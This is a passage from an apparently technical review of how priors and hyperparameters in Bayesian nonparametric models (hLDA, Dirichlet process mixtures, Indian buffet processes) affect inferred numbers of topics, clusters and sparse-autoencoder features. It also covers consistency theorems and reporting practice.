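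Analysts often keep the run whose tree has the highest posterior probability. That is a reasonable way to choose which tree to display, but they should still report the sizes of the trees from the other runs.

The results of programs that optimise instead of sampling also depend on where the programs start. For the nested hierarchical Dirichlet process, Paisley and colleagues build a starting tree with k-means, a standard clustering method that they use to divide the documents into a chosen number of groups, then divide each group again, and so on. The program then adds random noise to the topics. Because the user chooses the number of groups at each level, repeated runs all start with the same tree shape and may agree partly for that reason.

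### Moving the settings

The next step is to choose values that differ meaningfully under the prior. For the 536 *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, an analyst might start with a three-level tree and the middle value of each other setting below, then change one row at a time.

| Setting | Values | What they imply before fitting |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.1, 1, 10 | about 5, 32 and 300 topics |
| Number of levels | 3, 4, 5 | about 32, 92 and 207 topics at γ = 1 |
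| η | 0.01, 0.1, 1 | about 15, 154 and 1,539 imaginary words per topic |
| m | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 25%, 50% and 75% of words at the root |
| π | 1, 10, 100 | 1, 10 and 100 imaginary words per document |

The last three settings don't change the prior size of a three-level tree, because the nested CRP draws the paths without them. The analyst can judge their strength by comparing the number of imaginary words with the number of real ones. The abstracts contain about 68,000 words, so each topic in a 25-topic tree has about 2,700 on average. For an average topic, the prior on words is therefore almost negligible at η = 0.01, but not at η = 1.

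Changing one setting at a time requires 11 combinations, or 110 fits with ten runs of each. How long these take depends on the software. Chen and colleagues ran 70 rounds on 3,000 *New York Times* articles, which took 4,200 seconds with an older hLDA program and 38 seconds with their own. At those speeds, 110 fits of 70 rounds would take more than five days with the older program and just over an hour with theirs. A real analysis would need more rounds.

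Some effects appear only when two settings change together. In the earlier example with two short documents, raising γ from 0.1 to 10 changes which number of topics is more probable when η = 0.01, but not when η = 1. An analyst who tested γ only at η = 1 would miss this effect.

Trying every combination in the table would take 2,430 fits. Varying only γ and η together would take fewer. Chen and colleagues did this for a different purpose, with 13 values of each. Another option is to add two extreme combinations, one with every setting at the value that favours a large tree and one with every setting at the value that favours a small tree. These two would probably give a good idea of the full range of tree sizes.

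The last step guards against mistaking chance for an effect. In Koltcov and colleagues' results for Lenta, the number of third-level topics ranged from 31 to 67 at η = 0.001 and from 13 to 30 at η = 0.01. These ranges don't overlap, so the setting clearly had an effect. But an analyst who ran the program once at each value could have seen the number fall from 31 to 30 or from 67 to 13. At the second level, the two ranges were identical, so any difference between two single runs would have been mostly chance.

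### Cases where the groups held steady

Giordano and colleagues found a clear case where the prior barely affects the inferred number of clusters. They clustered 150 iris flowers of three species by four measurements, using a CRP prior on the clusters and a bell-shaped distribution for each one. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 4, the number of clusters expected under the prior rose from 1.5 to 15, but the inferred number stayed near three.

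This is strong evidence, because the change in γ multiplies the prior odds of four clusters over three by 40. The measurements must have supported three clusters strongly enough to outweigh this change. An analyst who expected two species would have reached the same answer as one who expected fifteen.

The data determined the number of clusters in the sample, but the predicted total after another 150 flowers rose from 3.0 to 5.6. Nearly all of this rise comes from the prior's CRP rule, under which the next flower after the first 150 opens a new cluster with probability γ/(γ + 150). Adding up the corresponding probabilities for the next 150 flowers gives 0.07 new clusters at γ = 0.1 and 2.7 at γ = 4. With the three existing clusters, the totals are 3.1 and 5.7.

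The result for the original flowers may also depend on the range of γ tested. In a 2018 version of the study, Giordano and colleagues raised γ from 0.5 to 15, which raises the number of clusters expected under the prior from about 3.5 to 36, and they inferred more clusters at large γ than at small γ. That version also used a simpler approximation, with a single best estimate of each cluster's centre and spread, so the wider range may not be the only reason the two versions' results differ.

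#### Estimating the change without refitting

Refitting a large model at many values of γ is slow, so Giordano and colleagues developed a way to estimate the changes from a single fit. They use variational Bayes, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The program takes a family of simple distributions and adjusts their parameters, here called x, until the mismatch with the posterior is as small as possible. At that point the slope of the mismatch is zero. A small change in γ tilts the slope, and x has to move to bring it back to zero:

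x(γ) ≈ x(γ₀) − H⁻¹J × (γ − γ₀).

Here γ₀ is the value used for the fit, J is the rate at which the slope changes with γ, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the mismatch curves. The result is more robust to changes in γ when the mismatch curves sharply at the optimum. For example, with a single parameter and J = −1, raising γ by 2 moves x by 0.04 if H is 50, but by 4 if H is 0.5.

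The program calculates H⁻¹J once. It can then estimate x for any other γ in about a thousandth of a second and recalculate the number of clusters from that estimate. For the iris data, calculating H⁻¹J took 0.02 seconds and a refit took 0.5 seconds. For a larger dataset of mouse genes, the times were 3 and 30 seconds.

The same derivative can be used to estimate the effect of giving the stick-breaking distribution a shape that no value of γ can produce. Giordano and colleagues searched for the shape that would change the number of clusters in the iris data most, letting the density rise or fall by a factor of up to 2.7 before rescaling. Even that shape changed the number only slightly.

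The method follows one solution as γ changes, so the derivative does not show when a quite different grouping becomes better. It is useful for quickly finding influential settings, but the analyst should then refit the model at those settings from new starting points.

#### Mouse genes and Kenyan birds

The second dataset had 42 measurements over time for each of 1,000 genes from mice infected with influenza. Giordano and colleagues fitted the model at γ = 6 and then moved γ to 0.1 and to 12, where the expected number of clusters under the prior is about 2 and 50. The probability that any two genes belong to the same cluster changed by no more than about 0.03. A biologist looking for genes that behave alike would have drawn the same conclusions at either extreme.

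The number of clusters may have been less stable than the probability that two genes share a cluster. Suppose each of the 1,000 genes independently has a 0.1% chance of being in an otherwise empty component. The component then has a 63% chance of containing at least one gene, which adds 0.63 to the expected number of clusters. The probability that any two genes share a cluster would change by at most about 0.002.

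Something similar happened with the third dataset, where the model is closest to a topic model. The dataset records genetic markers for 155 Taita thrushes, an endangered bird in Kenya. Each bird corresponds to a document, its genetic variants to words and the ancestral populations to topics. The number of populations was very sensitive to γ and nearly reached the truncation limit of 20 when γ = 7, but most of these populations were almost empty. When Giordano and colleagues counted only populations with more than 20 of the roughly 2,170 observed variants, the number stayed between two and four as γ moved from 0.5 to 7.

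The derivative predicted the total number of populations almost perfectly, but with the minimum size of 20, it did not predict the drop from three populations to two at γ = 0.5, which appeared only after refitting.

Some biological conclusions also depended on the prior. A few birds carried ancestry typical of another forest, which suggested past migration. The most damaging change to the stick-breaking distribution nearly halved the share of this ancestry in one group of birds but affected it less in another.

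#### Software faults

Chen, Damevski and colleagues tested a topic tree directly in *Modeling Hierarchical Usage Context for Software Exceptions based on Interaction Data* (2019). They fitted a nested hierarchical Dirichlet process to records of people using RobotStudio, a program for developing robot software. The data contained almost two million "documents", each a window of 50 commands, events or error reports.

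They first varied β, which controls how widely a document spreads over the branches, from 0.1 to 1. For 50 messages, this raises the expected number of branches at a node from about 1.4 to at most 4.5. The average number of topics per document at each of the first three levels hardly changed. They then varied the probability that a message stays at its current level, which in hLDA's notation moved m from 0.1 to 0.5 with π = 2. The numbers of topics mostly changed by less than 10%. They conclude that the model "tolerates uninformed selections of hyperparameters".

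This seems right for the two settings they tested. But they measured the number of topics in each document, not in the tree, so the tree's total could have changed more. They also left η and the branching parameter of the shared tree fixed.

### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in what they changed and what they measured, as well as in their results.

| Data | Setting | Largest value ÷ smallest | Quantity measured | Result |
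|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | γ | 40 | Clusters in the sample | Stayed near 3 |
| Mouse genes | γ | 120 | Probability that two genes share a cluster | Changed by at most about 0.03 |
| Thrushes | γ | 14 | All populations | Rose almost to the limit of 20 |
| Thrushes | γ | 14 | Populations above a minimum size | Stayed between 2 and 4 |
| RobotStudio | β | 10 | Topics per document | Hardly changed |
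| RobotStudio | m | 5 | Topics per document | Mostly changed by under 10% |
| 20 Newsgroups, hLDA | η | 1,000 | Second-level topics | Fell about a hundredfold |

The most important difference between the studies is probably which setting they changed. None of the studies that found stability changed η or its equivalent, the prior on what a cluster looks like, so they don't contradict Koltcov and colleagues and aren't evidence that η is harmless.

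The strength of the prior matters more than the ratio between the largest and smallest values tested. In the RobotStudio study, β added at most one imaginary message at each node to a document with 50 real ones, and the level setting added two. In the hLDA experiment, η = 1 added 50,965 imaginary words to every 20 Newsgroups topic, so its much larger effect is unsurprising.

The effect of γ seems to depend largely on how well the data separate the groups. The iris measurements clearly supported three clusters, but in Lee's noisy simulations the inferred count depended heavily on the hyperprior. A topic tree could combine both cases, with major subjects that appear at every setting and small branches that appear only at some. An analyst should therefore check each part of the tree as well as its total size.

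Counting only groups above a minimum size can make a result more stable, as in the thrush example. This is reasonable when a reader would ignore the tiny groups anyway. But the minimum is another setting, so the analyst should choose it before seeing the results and report the full count too.

Truncation can make a result look more robust than it is. If Giordano and colleagues had raised γ above 7 for the thrushes, the number of populations would have stayed near 20 because the program allowed no more. The iris model allowed 15 clusters, far more than the three it found, so the limit cannot explain that result. In the RobotStudio study, the user set the maximum depth and the maximum number of nodes at each level. Without the size of the fitted tree, we cannot tell whether those limits restricted it.

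### Choosing a size by prediction

Sensitivity analysis shows how much the settings matter, but it does not identify the best ones. To find those, analysts need a measure of quality that does not depend on the prior over trees. The most common is held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to words left out of the fitting.

Chen and colleagues set aside some documents and fitted the tree to the rest. For each document set aside, the program used half of the words to infer its path and level weights, then predicted the other half. They report the result as perplexity:

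perplexity = exp(−log-likelihood / number of words).

A model that gave 1,000 words equal probability would have a perplexity of 1,000, and lower values are better. Perplexity is calculated on new words, so a tree that has only memorised its own documents scores worse.

But a tree that predicts well may not have the number of topics readers want. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024), a review, reports that perplexity often overestimates the number of topics in simulations, possibly because splitting a broad topic can improve predictions slightly even when people would see only one subject. The review also describes a faster method, which applies a standard matrix decomposition to the word counts and estimates the number of topics as the number of components above a threshold. Under certain conditions, this method finds the true number as the data grow, but nobody knows how best to set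 the threshold from the data. According to the review, no method is best on every dataset.

Bulatov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a much broader test. They fitted several types of flat topic model to seven collections, with three random starts for each number of topics. They then compared measures for choosing that number, based on prediction, stability, differences between topics and model complexity. The best number varied with the measure and the type of model. They conclude that the number of topics is not "an absolute property of a particular corpus" and that these measures are far from reliable. They excluded models that infer the number of topics, partly because such models add their own settings.

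Their check for a clear best value would also be useful for trees. They take every number of topics whose score is within 7% of the gap between the best and worst scores, measured from the best. If these numbers are not next to each other, the measure gives several competing best values. If the best number is at the edge of the range tested, a better one may lie outside it.

### Choosing a size by Renyi entropy

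Koltcov and colleagues proposed a different measure, Renyi entropy, which requires no unseen documents. It uses the words that are more probable in a topic than they would be if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. For a vocabulary of V words, the threshold is 1/V. Let T be the number of topics at one level, ρ the share of all V × T word–topic pairs above the threshold, and P the total probability of those words in an average topic. Their definitions then give

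Renyi entropy = −(T ln ρ + ln P) / (T − 1).

The best number of topics is the one with the lowest entropy. Suppose P stays at 80%, and ρ falls from 10% with two topics to 5% with ten and 1% with a hundred, because narrower topics use fewer words. The entropy is 4.8 with two topics, 3.4 with ten and 4.7 with a hundred, so ten is the best of the three.

The entropy measure worked fairly well for hierarchical additive regularization of topic models (hARTM), in which the user sets the number of topics at each level. For collections with two levels of labels, entropy had two minima as the number of topics increased.

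| Collection | First minimum | Labels at first level | Second minimum | Labels at second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Science | 10 | 7 | 36–42 | 33 |
| Amazon | 10 | 6 | 38 | 27 |

For the two collections with a single level of labels, the entropy had only one minimum, at 7 topics for Lenta, which has 10 classes, and at 14 for 20 Newsgroups, which has 20. Koltcov and colleagues consider both close to the labels, since some of the classes overlap. The measure distinguished one level from two in all four cases, and an analyst using it without labels would have come much closer to the labelled numbers than hLDA did at most values of η. Log-likelihood could not do this because it changed steadily with the number of topics and had no clear best value.

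The results were weaker for hierarchical Pachinko allocation, in which a topic can have several parents. The measure could identify only one level, and the position of its minimum depended on η. For the Amazon reviews, the minimum moved from 19 topics at η = 0.001 to 3 at η = 1. Entropy was lowest overall at η = 0.4 with 7 topics, close to the 6 labelled categories, so the measure could at least be used to choose η and the number of topics together.

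It could not do the same for hLDA, partly because the counts were unstable at small η and wrong at larger values. A more basic difficulty is that the number of topics in hLDA is an output, so changing η changes both the smoothing and the size of the tree. In the other two models, the analyst sets the number of topics directly and can vary it without changing anything else.

Bulatov and colleagues found that a threshold of 1/V worked poorly in some cases, so they also tried half and twice that value. Koltcov and colleagues warn that narrow topics deep in a tree may consist of words whose probabilities are too small for the measure to detect. They recommend the measure for only one or two levels.

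Another possible test is whether readers find the tree useful. The RobotStudio researchers showed parts of their tree to the program's developers, and six replied. The developers rated how well each part helped them understand a particular error, on a scale of 1 to 10. The part about one error averaged 7.8, but the parts about four other errors got only about 4 each. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the ratings suggest that some parts of a tree can be useful when others are not, which a single score for the whole tree would hide.

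### What to report with a fitted tree

A reader can judge the size of a published tree only if the analyst provides enough information to separate the documents' contribution from that of the settings. A report should include:

- the number of documents, the number of words and the size of the vocabulary after any filtering;
- every setting, hyperprior and limit on depth or topics, and which of them the program inferred;
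- the expected number of topics under the prior, with its standard deviation;
- the software, the number of rounds, the starting trees and the range of sizes across repeated runs;
- the range of sizes when each setting changed, and when several changed together;
- any minimum size for counting a topic, along with the full count;
- the reason for choosing the final settings, including any measure used and the alternatives tried;
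- which topics appeared in nearly all the fits and which appeared in only a few.

A report can state most of this in a few sentences. With invented results, one on the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts might read: "The tree has 25 topics on three levels. Ten runs gave 22–29 topics, and the prior mean is 32 with a standard deviation of 10. Changing γ from 0.1 to 10 gave 17–44 topics, and changing η from 0.01 to 1 gave 8–190. Topics on databases, algorithms and networks appeared in every fit with more than ten topics." A reader could then rely on the three subjects but would know not to treat 25 as the number of topics in the journal.

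## Judging whether the inferred count is a fact about the corpus

A larger collection may not stop the topic count from changing with the settings. More documents would eventually outweigh any prior and bring analysts with different settings to the same count only if the posterior were consistent, meaning that it settles on the true value as the data grow without limit. The posterior for the number of groups in a mixture is often inconsistent, even with data much simpler than text.

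### One normal distribution, more than one cluster

In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, Miller and Harrison (2013) fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to observations from a single normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In this model, a CRP divides the observations into clusters, and each cluster has a normal distribution with its own mean. They gave the model the correct variance and fixed γ at 1. The right number of clusters is one, but they proved that the posterior probability of one cluster goes to 0 as the sample grows.

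The CRP partly explains this. When γ = 1, it puts all n observations at one table with probability 1/n. It puts one observation alone and the rest together with probability 1/(n − 1), because any of the n could be the one left out. The prior odds between these two arrangements are therefore nearly even, however large the sample.

The data do little to change those odds. Moving one observation to its own cluster makes the data less probable by a factor of at most about 1.4, because the prior on cluster means covers the region where the observations lie. Moving an observation that is far from 0 makes the data more probable. These factors average about 1 over the whole sample.

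The same reasoning applies to larger splits. Splitting off k observations has prior odds of about 1/k relative to keeping everything together, and the effect on the likelihood again averages out. Adding these odds over all k gives odds for two clusters over one of roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with more terms as the sample grows. This sum grows without limit, so the probability of one cluster must fall to 0, but it may fall slowly because the sum grows only logarithmically.

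In *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components* (2013), Miller and Harrison extended the argument to Pitman–Yor mixtures with fixed parameters and to any true number of components. The result is weaker, because the probability of the true number does not approach 1 but need not go to 0. However, it applies to many more kinds of data, including normal, exponential and multinomial distributions. The multinomial case is the closest to text, because it describes word counts in documents of equal length with one topic each.

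Miller and Harrison trace the result mainly to the sizes of the clusters, rather than to the prior's growing number of clusters. If a CRP has produced exactly two clusters, the probability that they have sizes a and n − a is proportional to 1/(a × (n − a)), which favours very unequal splits. With 536 items, there is a 33% probability that the smaller cluster has at most 1% of them. With a million items, that probability is 68%. In their simulations with four overlapping normal distributions, the model typically fitted four large clusters and a few tiny extra ones.

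The result matters because researchers read these posteriors as counts. Biologists have used software based on a Dirichlet process mixture to infer the number of populations in species from sardines to geckos. Miller and Harrison consider this a misuse of the model rather than a defect in it, since the model estimates the overall distribution of the data very well.

### Large groups and small ones

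Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, studied what share of observations the extra clusters hold when the data come from K components of the same known shape at different locations and γ is fixed. The share outside the K largest clusters shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√n or faster, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts it by a factor of almost ten or more. The total number of clusters, however, keeps growing in proportion to γ log n, as it does under the prior.

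With more data, an analyst would learn the K largest clusters more precisely, but the total count would still depend on γ. The result for the K largest clusters holds for any γ. The proof for the total count requires γ to be above some threshold, and Ascolani is unsure whether that condition is necessary.

Giordano and colleagues' thrush populations followed a similar pattern. Ascolani shows that a truncation limit of K or more components is enough to recover the main groups. But the number of components needed to reproduce the full clustering grows like log n, so a fixed limit eventually changes the total count even when it does not affect the main groups.

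### Conditions under which the count can settle

The theorems so far assume a fixed γ, but many analysts infer it. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* that a hyperprior on γ can restore consistency. When γ is fixed, the prior weight of an extra cluster stays the same as observations arrive, but under a hyperprior that weight becomes the average value of γ given the current number of clusters, and this average falls roughly as 1/log n. If the number of clusters stops growing, the inferred γ goes to 0 and the extra clusters become less and less probable.

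This correction is slow, because log n only doubles between a thousand observations and a million. The proof also has demanding conditions:

- Each component has a limited range, as a uniform or truncated normal distribution does.
- The ranges of different components do not overlap.
- The model uses the correct shape for the components.
- The hyperprior makes large values of γ sufficiently improbable.

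In one example with a uniform distribution, a gamma hyperprior meets the condition if its rate is at least 38. Gamma(1, 38) has a mean of 0.026, far below the mean of 1 under the common Gamma(1, 1). The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so Gamma(1, 1) might also work. The separation requirement is a more serious obstacle for text, because topics share a lot of vocabulary.

Other remedies change the prior more directly. Ascolani and colleagues report that Ohn and Lin (2022) lower γ on a fixed schedule as the sample grows. The posterior then concentrates on finite numbers of clusters, which is necessary for consistency but does not guarantee the right number. Zeng and Duan (2020) change the stick-breaking rule to build an infinite mixture that estimates the number of clusters consistently.

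For data from a finite but unknown number of components, Miller and Harrison recommend the simpler approach of putting a prior on that number. The model first draws the number of components, then their proportions and parameters. Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior concentrates on the true number if the component shapes are correct and no two different mixtures give the same distribution. The approach remains a standard choice. *CliPS* (2026), which presents a method for describing clusters, lists it alongside Dirichlet process mixtures with a prior on γ and finite mixtures that deliberately have too many components.

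Setting a finite upper limit is not enough to restore consistency. Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, proved that several finite versions of these priors are also inconsistent when the limit exceeds the true number. The weights of the surplus components can shrink to zero while a few observations remain assigned to them. Alamichel and colleagues also extended an existing method that removes the surplus components from the fitted mixture, and proved that it gives a consistent count. To use it, the analyst needs to know how fast the model's posterior converges.

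### When the component shapes are slightly wrong

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, studied the model that is consistent in Nobile's theorem, which has a prior on a finite number of components, but did not assume that the component shapes are correct. If the data do not come from any finite mixture of the assumed shapes, the posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to 0 as data accumulate. The inferred number therefore rises without limit, however small the error in the shapes.

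In the first of the proof's two steps, Cai and colleagues show that the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. This step requires that mixtures of the assumed shapes can approximate that distribution arbitrarily closely, and that the prior gives such mixtures some probability.

They then show that, for any number k, mixtures with at most k components cannot come arbitrarily close to the true distribution. If a sequence of them did, it would converge either to another mixture with at most k components or to something with an infinitely flat or infinitely narrow part, and the true distribution is neither. Similarly, polygons can approximate a circle as closely as one likes, but a polygon with at most ten sides always misses by some minimum amount. More precise measurements rule out ten sides, then a hundred, and so on.

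Cai and colleagues checked this with samples of 50 to 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two normal distributions, the number of components inferred with a mixture of normals settled at the correct value. When the data came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the number kept rising as the sample grew. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normals.

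An upper limit on the number of components changes where the posterior ends up but does not make the estimate reliable. With a prior that allowed one to six components, the posterior for the data from two Laplace distributions concentrated on six. Cai and colleagues prove that this happens in general if the posterior concentrates on a well-behaved set of mixtures that use every available component. They assume this condition rather than derive it, but consider it reasonable. A count that reaches the limit therefore mostly reflects the limit, not the data.

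The same pattern appeared in real data. Cai and colleagues fitted mixtures of normals to gene activity in about 3,000 mouse brain cells, using random subsets of increasing size. With 100 cells, the posterior captured the known number of cell types, but with more cells it moved to higher and higher numbers. Data from human lung tissue behaved similarly. At each sample size, the posterior appeared to concentrate on a few values, so someone with a single dataset would have seen a fairly confident estimate and no sign that it would change with more data.

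The gene data are weaker evidence than the simulations, because a larger sample of cells may contain rare types or real subtypes that the labels leave out. The simulated Laplace data had no additional clusters to find, so the error in the assumed cluster shapes must have caused the rise in the inferred count.

#### The two causes compared

In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022), Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues compared the effect of the Dirichlet process with that of assuming the wrong cluster shape. They used the same mouse cells, which have seven known types, and kept only the ten most variable genes. One version of the model let genes vary together within a cluster, and the other assumed that they varied independently. The table gives the most probable number of clusters.

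| Prior | Genes can vary together | Genes vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| Prior on a finite number of components | 8 | 16 |
| Dirichlet process, with γ inferred | 8 | 18 |

The more restrictive shape roughly doubled the number of clusters, whereas the choice of prior added at most two. The extra clusters mostly came from splitting the flexible model's larger clusters, so the results were still interpretable.

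In simulations with four true clusters and 10,000 observations, the Dirichlet process often added a few small clusters. A suitable summary of the sampler's output removed them in all 50 datasets. When the model assumed the wrong cluster shape, no summary removed the resulting extra clusters, and the most reliable method usually gave seven clusters. The count also depends on the summary method, since different methods gave between 8 and 30 clusters for a single fitted model of the mouse cells.

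### What carries over to topic trees

These theorems concern mixtures in which each observation belongs to one component. The proofs do not apply directly to hLDA because a document draws words from several topics along a path, and the groups are nested. The two mechanisms behind the proofs can still operate in hLDA, probably with very different strengths.

The small extra clusters should be a minor problem when documents are long and the model is correct. Suppose document A from the earlier example, with five uses of c and five of a, belongs to a well-established topic where each of those words has probability one half. With a vocabulary of 100 words and η = 0.01, the document is about 59,000 times less probable in a new topic than in the established one. In the normal example, the corresponding factor was at most about 1.4.

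If all the documents in the topic were like A, the total odds of splitting off any one of them would be about γ to 59,000, however many there were. The odds are usually much lower for real documents, because they use many different words and a new topic starts with no data on any of them. Miller and Harrison's theorem for multinomial data still holds in the limit, because a large enough collection would also contain very unusual documents that fit a new topic far better. But it might take more documents than anyone will ever write for these to matter.

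Wrong shapes are likely to be the larger problem, because real documents are not random draws from a bag of words. Suppose that half the writers on one subject always use "car" and the other half always use "automobile", ten times per document. A single topic that gives each word a probability of one half gives each document's ten words a probability of 1 in 1,024. If each word has its own topic, that probability is one half, because the only uncertainty is which topic the document uses. Ignoring the penalty for learning the topics, each document is 512 times more probable with two topics than with one, and twenty such documents favour two topics by about 10⁵⁴ to 1.

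Here γ has almost no influence. Analysts who set it to quite different values would agree on two topics, and more documents would make them more certain. Yet most readers would see one subject and two ways of writing about it. Agreement between settings therefore shows that the documents determined the number of topics, but not that each topic is a separate subject.

Cai and colleagues' theorem does not strictly apply even to documents with one topic each. A fixed vocabulary and a fixed document length allow only finitely many possible documents, so some finite number of topics can reproduce any distribution that an unlimited number could. The argument that every finite number of topics eventually fails therefore does not hold. This offers little protection in practice, because the number of topics required could be far larger than the number of subjects a reader would recognise.

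Some newer theorems do concern topic models. In *Dirichlet moment tensors and the correspondence between admixture and mixture*, Do, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) proved an exact correspondence between LDA and the simpler model with one topic per document. They used it to study what happens when the analyst fits more topics than generated the documents, and found that longer documents can make it possible to recover the true topics at a good rate. As in Ascolani's theorem, fitting too many groups need not spoil the estimates of the real ones.

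Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*, showed that long documents contain enough information to identify a finite topic tree under certain regularity conditions. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to treat a tree as a discovery about a collection, but both papers' results apply only to documents that the model could have produced, and neither covers the unlimited tree of the nested CRP.

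Chakraborty and colleagues also give evidence that LDA's geometry doesn't fit real news articles. Under LDA, the word proportions of all documents lie within one region whose corners are the topics. In *New York Times* articles from 2016, sports and world news instead occupied roughly separate regions that seemed to share a corner. A tree can represent this pattern, so some of the extra structure it finds may be real. But the tree still treats each document as a bag of words, and it can split a subject because of how people write.

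### When the number should grow

In all of these results, a rising count is a failure because the data came from a fixed number of components. A journal is different, since its field keeps producing new subjects. Miller and Harrison accept that if there are infinitely many components, it is sensible to use the posterior to infer how many have appeared so far. On this view, a growing tree is correct, and there is no final number of topics to reach.

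This is a good defence of a growing count, but it doesn't justify every new topic. A count can also grow because the CRP creates small clusters or because the model splits subjects it describes badly. An analyst can investigate the cause by fitting the tree to nested random samples, as Cai and colleagues did with cells. For 134, 268 and 536 *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, the prior for a three-level tree at γ = 1 gives about 22, 27 and 32 topics. Faster growth would suggest that the documents are adding topics beyond those expected from the prior.

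The next step is to inspect the new topics. A new branch that has its own vocabulary and appears in repeated fits is probably a subject that the smaller sample missed. If an old topic has split into two that differ mainly in style or choice of synonyms, the bag-of-words assumption is a more likely cause. Tiny branches that change from run to run may come from the CRP or the sampler.

Even if every topic is a real subject, the reported number of topics depends on the sample size. To compare the range of subjects in the *Journal of the ACM* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, an analyst should therefore fit the tree to equal numbers of abstracts from each.

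## Letting a sparse autoencoder set its own width

A nonparametric prior could in principle spare researchers from choosing an SAE's width, because it allows any number of directions and the activations determine which numbers are more probable. The CRP is the wrong prior for this. Models built on it allow each item to belong to only one group (Griffiths and Ghahramani, *The Indian Buffet Process*, 2011), whereas an SAE describes every input with many latents.

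### A prior for items with many features

The Indian buffet process (IBP) is the counterpart of the CRP for items that can have several features each. Customers are items, dishes are features, and the buffet has infinitely many dishes. In the version that Ghahramani, Griffiths and Sollich (2006) describe in *Bayesian nonparametric latent feature models*, the first customer takes a random number of dishes, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean α. The ith customer then

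- takes each dish that m earlier customers took, with probability m/i,
- takes some new dishes, whose number has a Poisson distribution with mean α/i.

For an SAE, the items would be tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. Suppose α is 50. The first token has about 50 features. The second shares half of those on average and adds about 25 new ones, so it also has about 50. The third adds about 17. Every token has 50 features on average, so α is the expected L0.

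The expected total number of features after n tokens is α × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n). For a billion tokens the sum is 21.3, so with α = 50 the expected total is about 1,065. The total also has a Poisson distribution, with a standard deviation of only 33, so the prior puts nearly all its probability on widths close to 1,065, which most researchers would find far too small. Hatua and colleagues trained autoencoders at five widths, from about 4,000 to 64,000, all well above that range.

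Ghahramani and colleagues consider it a defect that α controls both the number of features per item and the overall number. They add a second parameter, here called c, that changes the total and leaves the average per item at α. The expected total becomes

α × (c/c + c/(c + 1) + … + c/(c + n − 1)),

which is α times the expected number of tables in a Chinese restaurant with branching parameter c. With c = 1 this is the original IBP. With c = 100, the same 50 features per token give about 81,000 features in a billion tokens.

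### How the exponent sets the width

Growth is still logarithmic in both versions. Teh and Görür (2009), in *Indian Buffet Processes with Power-law Behavior*, added a third parameter, an exponent σ between 0 and 1, which works like the discount in the Pitman–Yor process. After n customers, the next one takes a dish that m others took with probability (m − σ)/(n + c), and the expected number of new dishes is α multiplied by n fractions:

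α × (c + σ)/(c + 1) × (c + 1 + σ)/(c + 2) × … × (c + n − 1 + σ)/(c + n).

When c = 1, the expected numbers of new dishes for all the customers add up to a simple total. For large n it is very nearly

(α/σ) × (n^σ / Γ(1 + σ) − 1).

With σ = 0.3 and a billion tokens, n^σ is 501 and Γ(1.3) is 0.897, so the bracket is 557 and the total is about 93,000 for α = 50. The table gives totals for other exponents. Its last column includes only features that occur on more than one token in a million, because an SAE could hardly learn a useful direction from a few examples.

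| Exponent σ | Features in 100 million tokens | Features in a billion tokens | Features on more than one token in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 1,065 | 690 |
| 0.1 | 2,800 | 3,700 | 1,500 |
| 0.3 | 46,000 | 93,000 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 million | 3.6 million | 64,000 |

L0 is 50 in every row. A researcher who knows how many latents should be active on a token therefore knows α but almost nothing about the width, which depends on the exponent σ. This remains largely true when rare features are left out. At σ = 0.5, about half of the 3.6 million features would occur on exactly one token, but the expected number of reasonably common features is still over 90 times larger than at σ = 0.

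The parameter c can also produce a large width, as the example with c = 100 shows, but the width then grows less with more data than it does when σ = 0.3. With ten billion tokens, the total rises from 81,000 to 92,000 when c = 100 and σ = 0, and from 93,000 to 186,000 when c = 1 and σ = 0.3.

The exponent σ can be estimated from data. Teh and Görür treated each of the 20 newsgroups as a separate collection, with documents as items and the words that occur in them as features, and found the σ that made the data most probable. It was 0.47 on average and varied by about 0.1 between newsgroups, and the fitted model matched vocabulary growth much better than one with σ = 0. But the estimate would have to be very precise to be useful, because at α = 50, c = 1 and a billion tokens, increasing σ from 0.37 to 0.57 raises the expected width from about 325,000 to 13 million.

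Predictive accuracy may not help to determine the exponent precisely. Teh and Görür assigned documents to newsgroups with two models, one with a free exponent and one without. When trained on a fifth of the documents, the first was 79.9% accurate and the second 78.7%. When trained on three fifths, both were 85.5% accurate.

More recent users of the prior infer its settings, for the same reasons that apply to γ and η. In *An Infinite BART Model*, Battiston and Luo (2025) use the prior in a regression method that adds up many small decision trees, and say that their version "automatically selects the number of decision trees". They put gamma hyperpriors on all three settings because, they say, the pattern of features is sensitive to them. In *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models*, Ghilotti, Camerlenghi and Rigon (2024) take a more direct approach and put a prior on the number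 of possible features, which is finite but unknown. They use such models to estimate how many plant species a region contains. With this approach, a researcher training an SAE would state a belief about the total number of features, which is easier to examine than an exponent.

There is some evidence that a model with an IBP prior can find the right features when the data are sums of features. Ghahramani and colleagues generated 100 tiny, noisy images in which each of four shapes appeared with probability one half. Their Gibbs sampler started with a single feature, and the four most common features it inferred matched the four shapes. At α = 2, the average number of shapes in an image, the expected number of features under the prior alone is about ten. Matching the four most common features is a weaker result than finding exactly four, and the data fit the model's assumptions.

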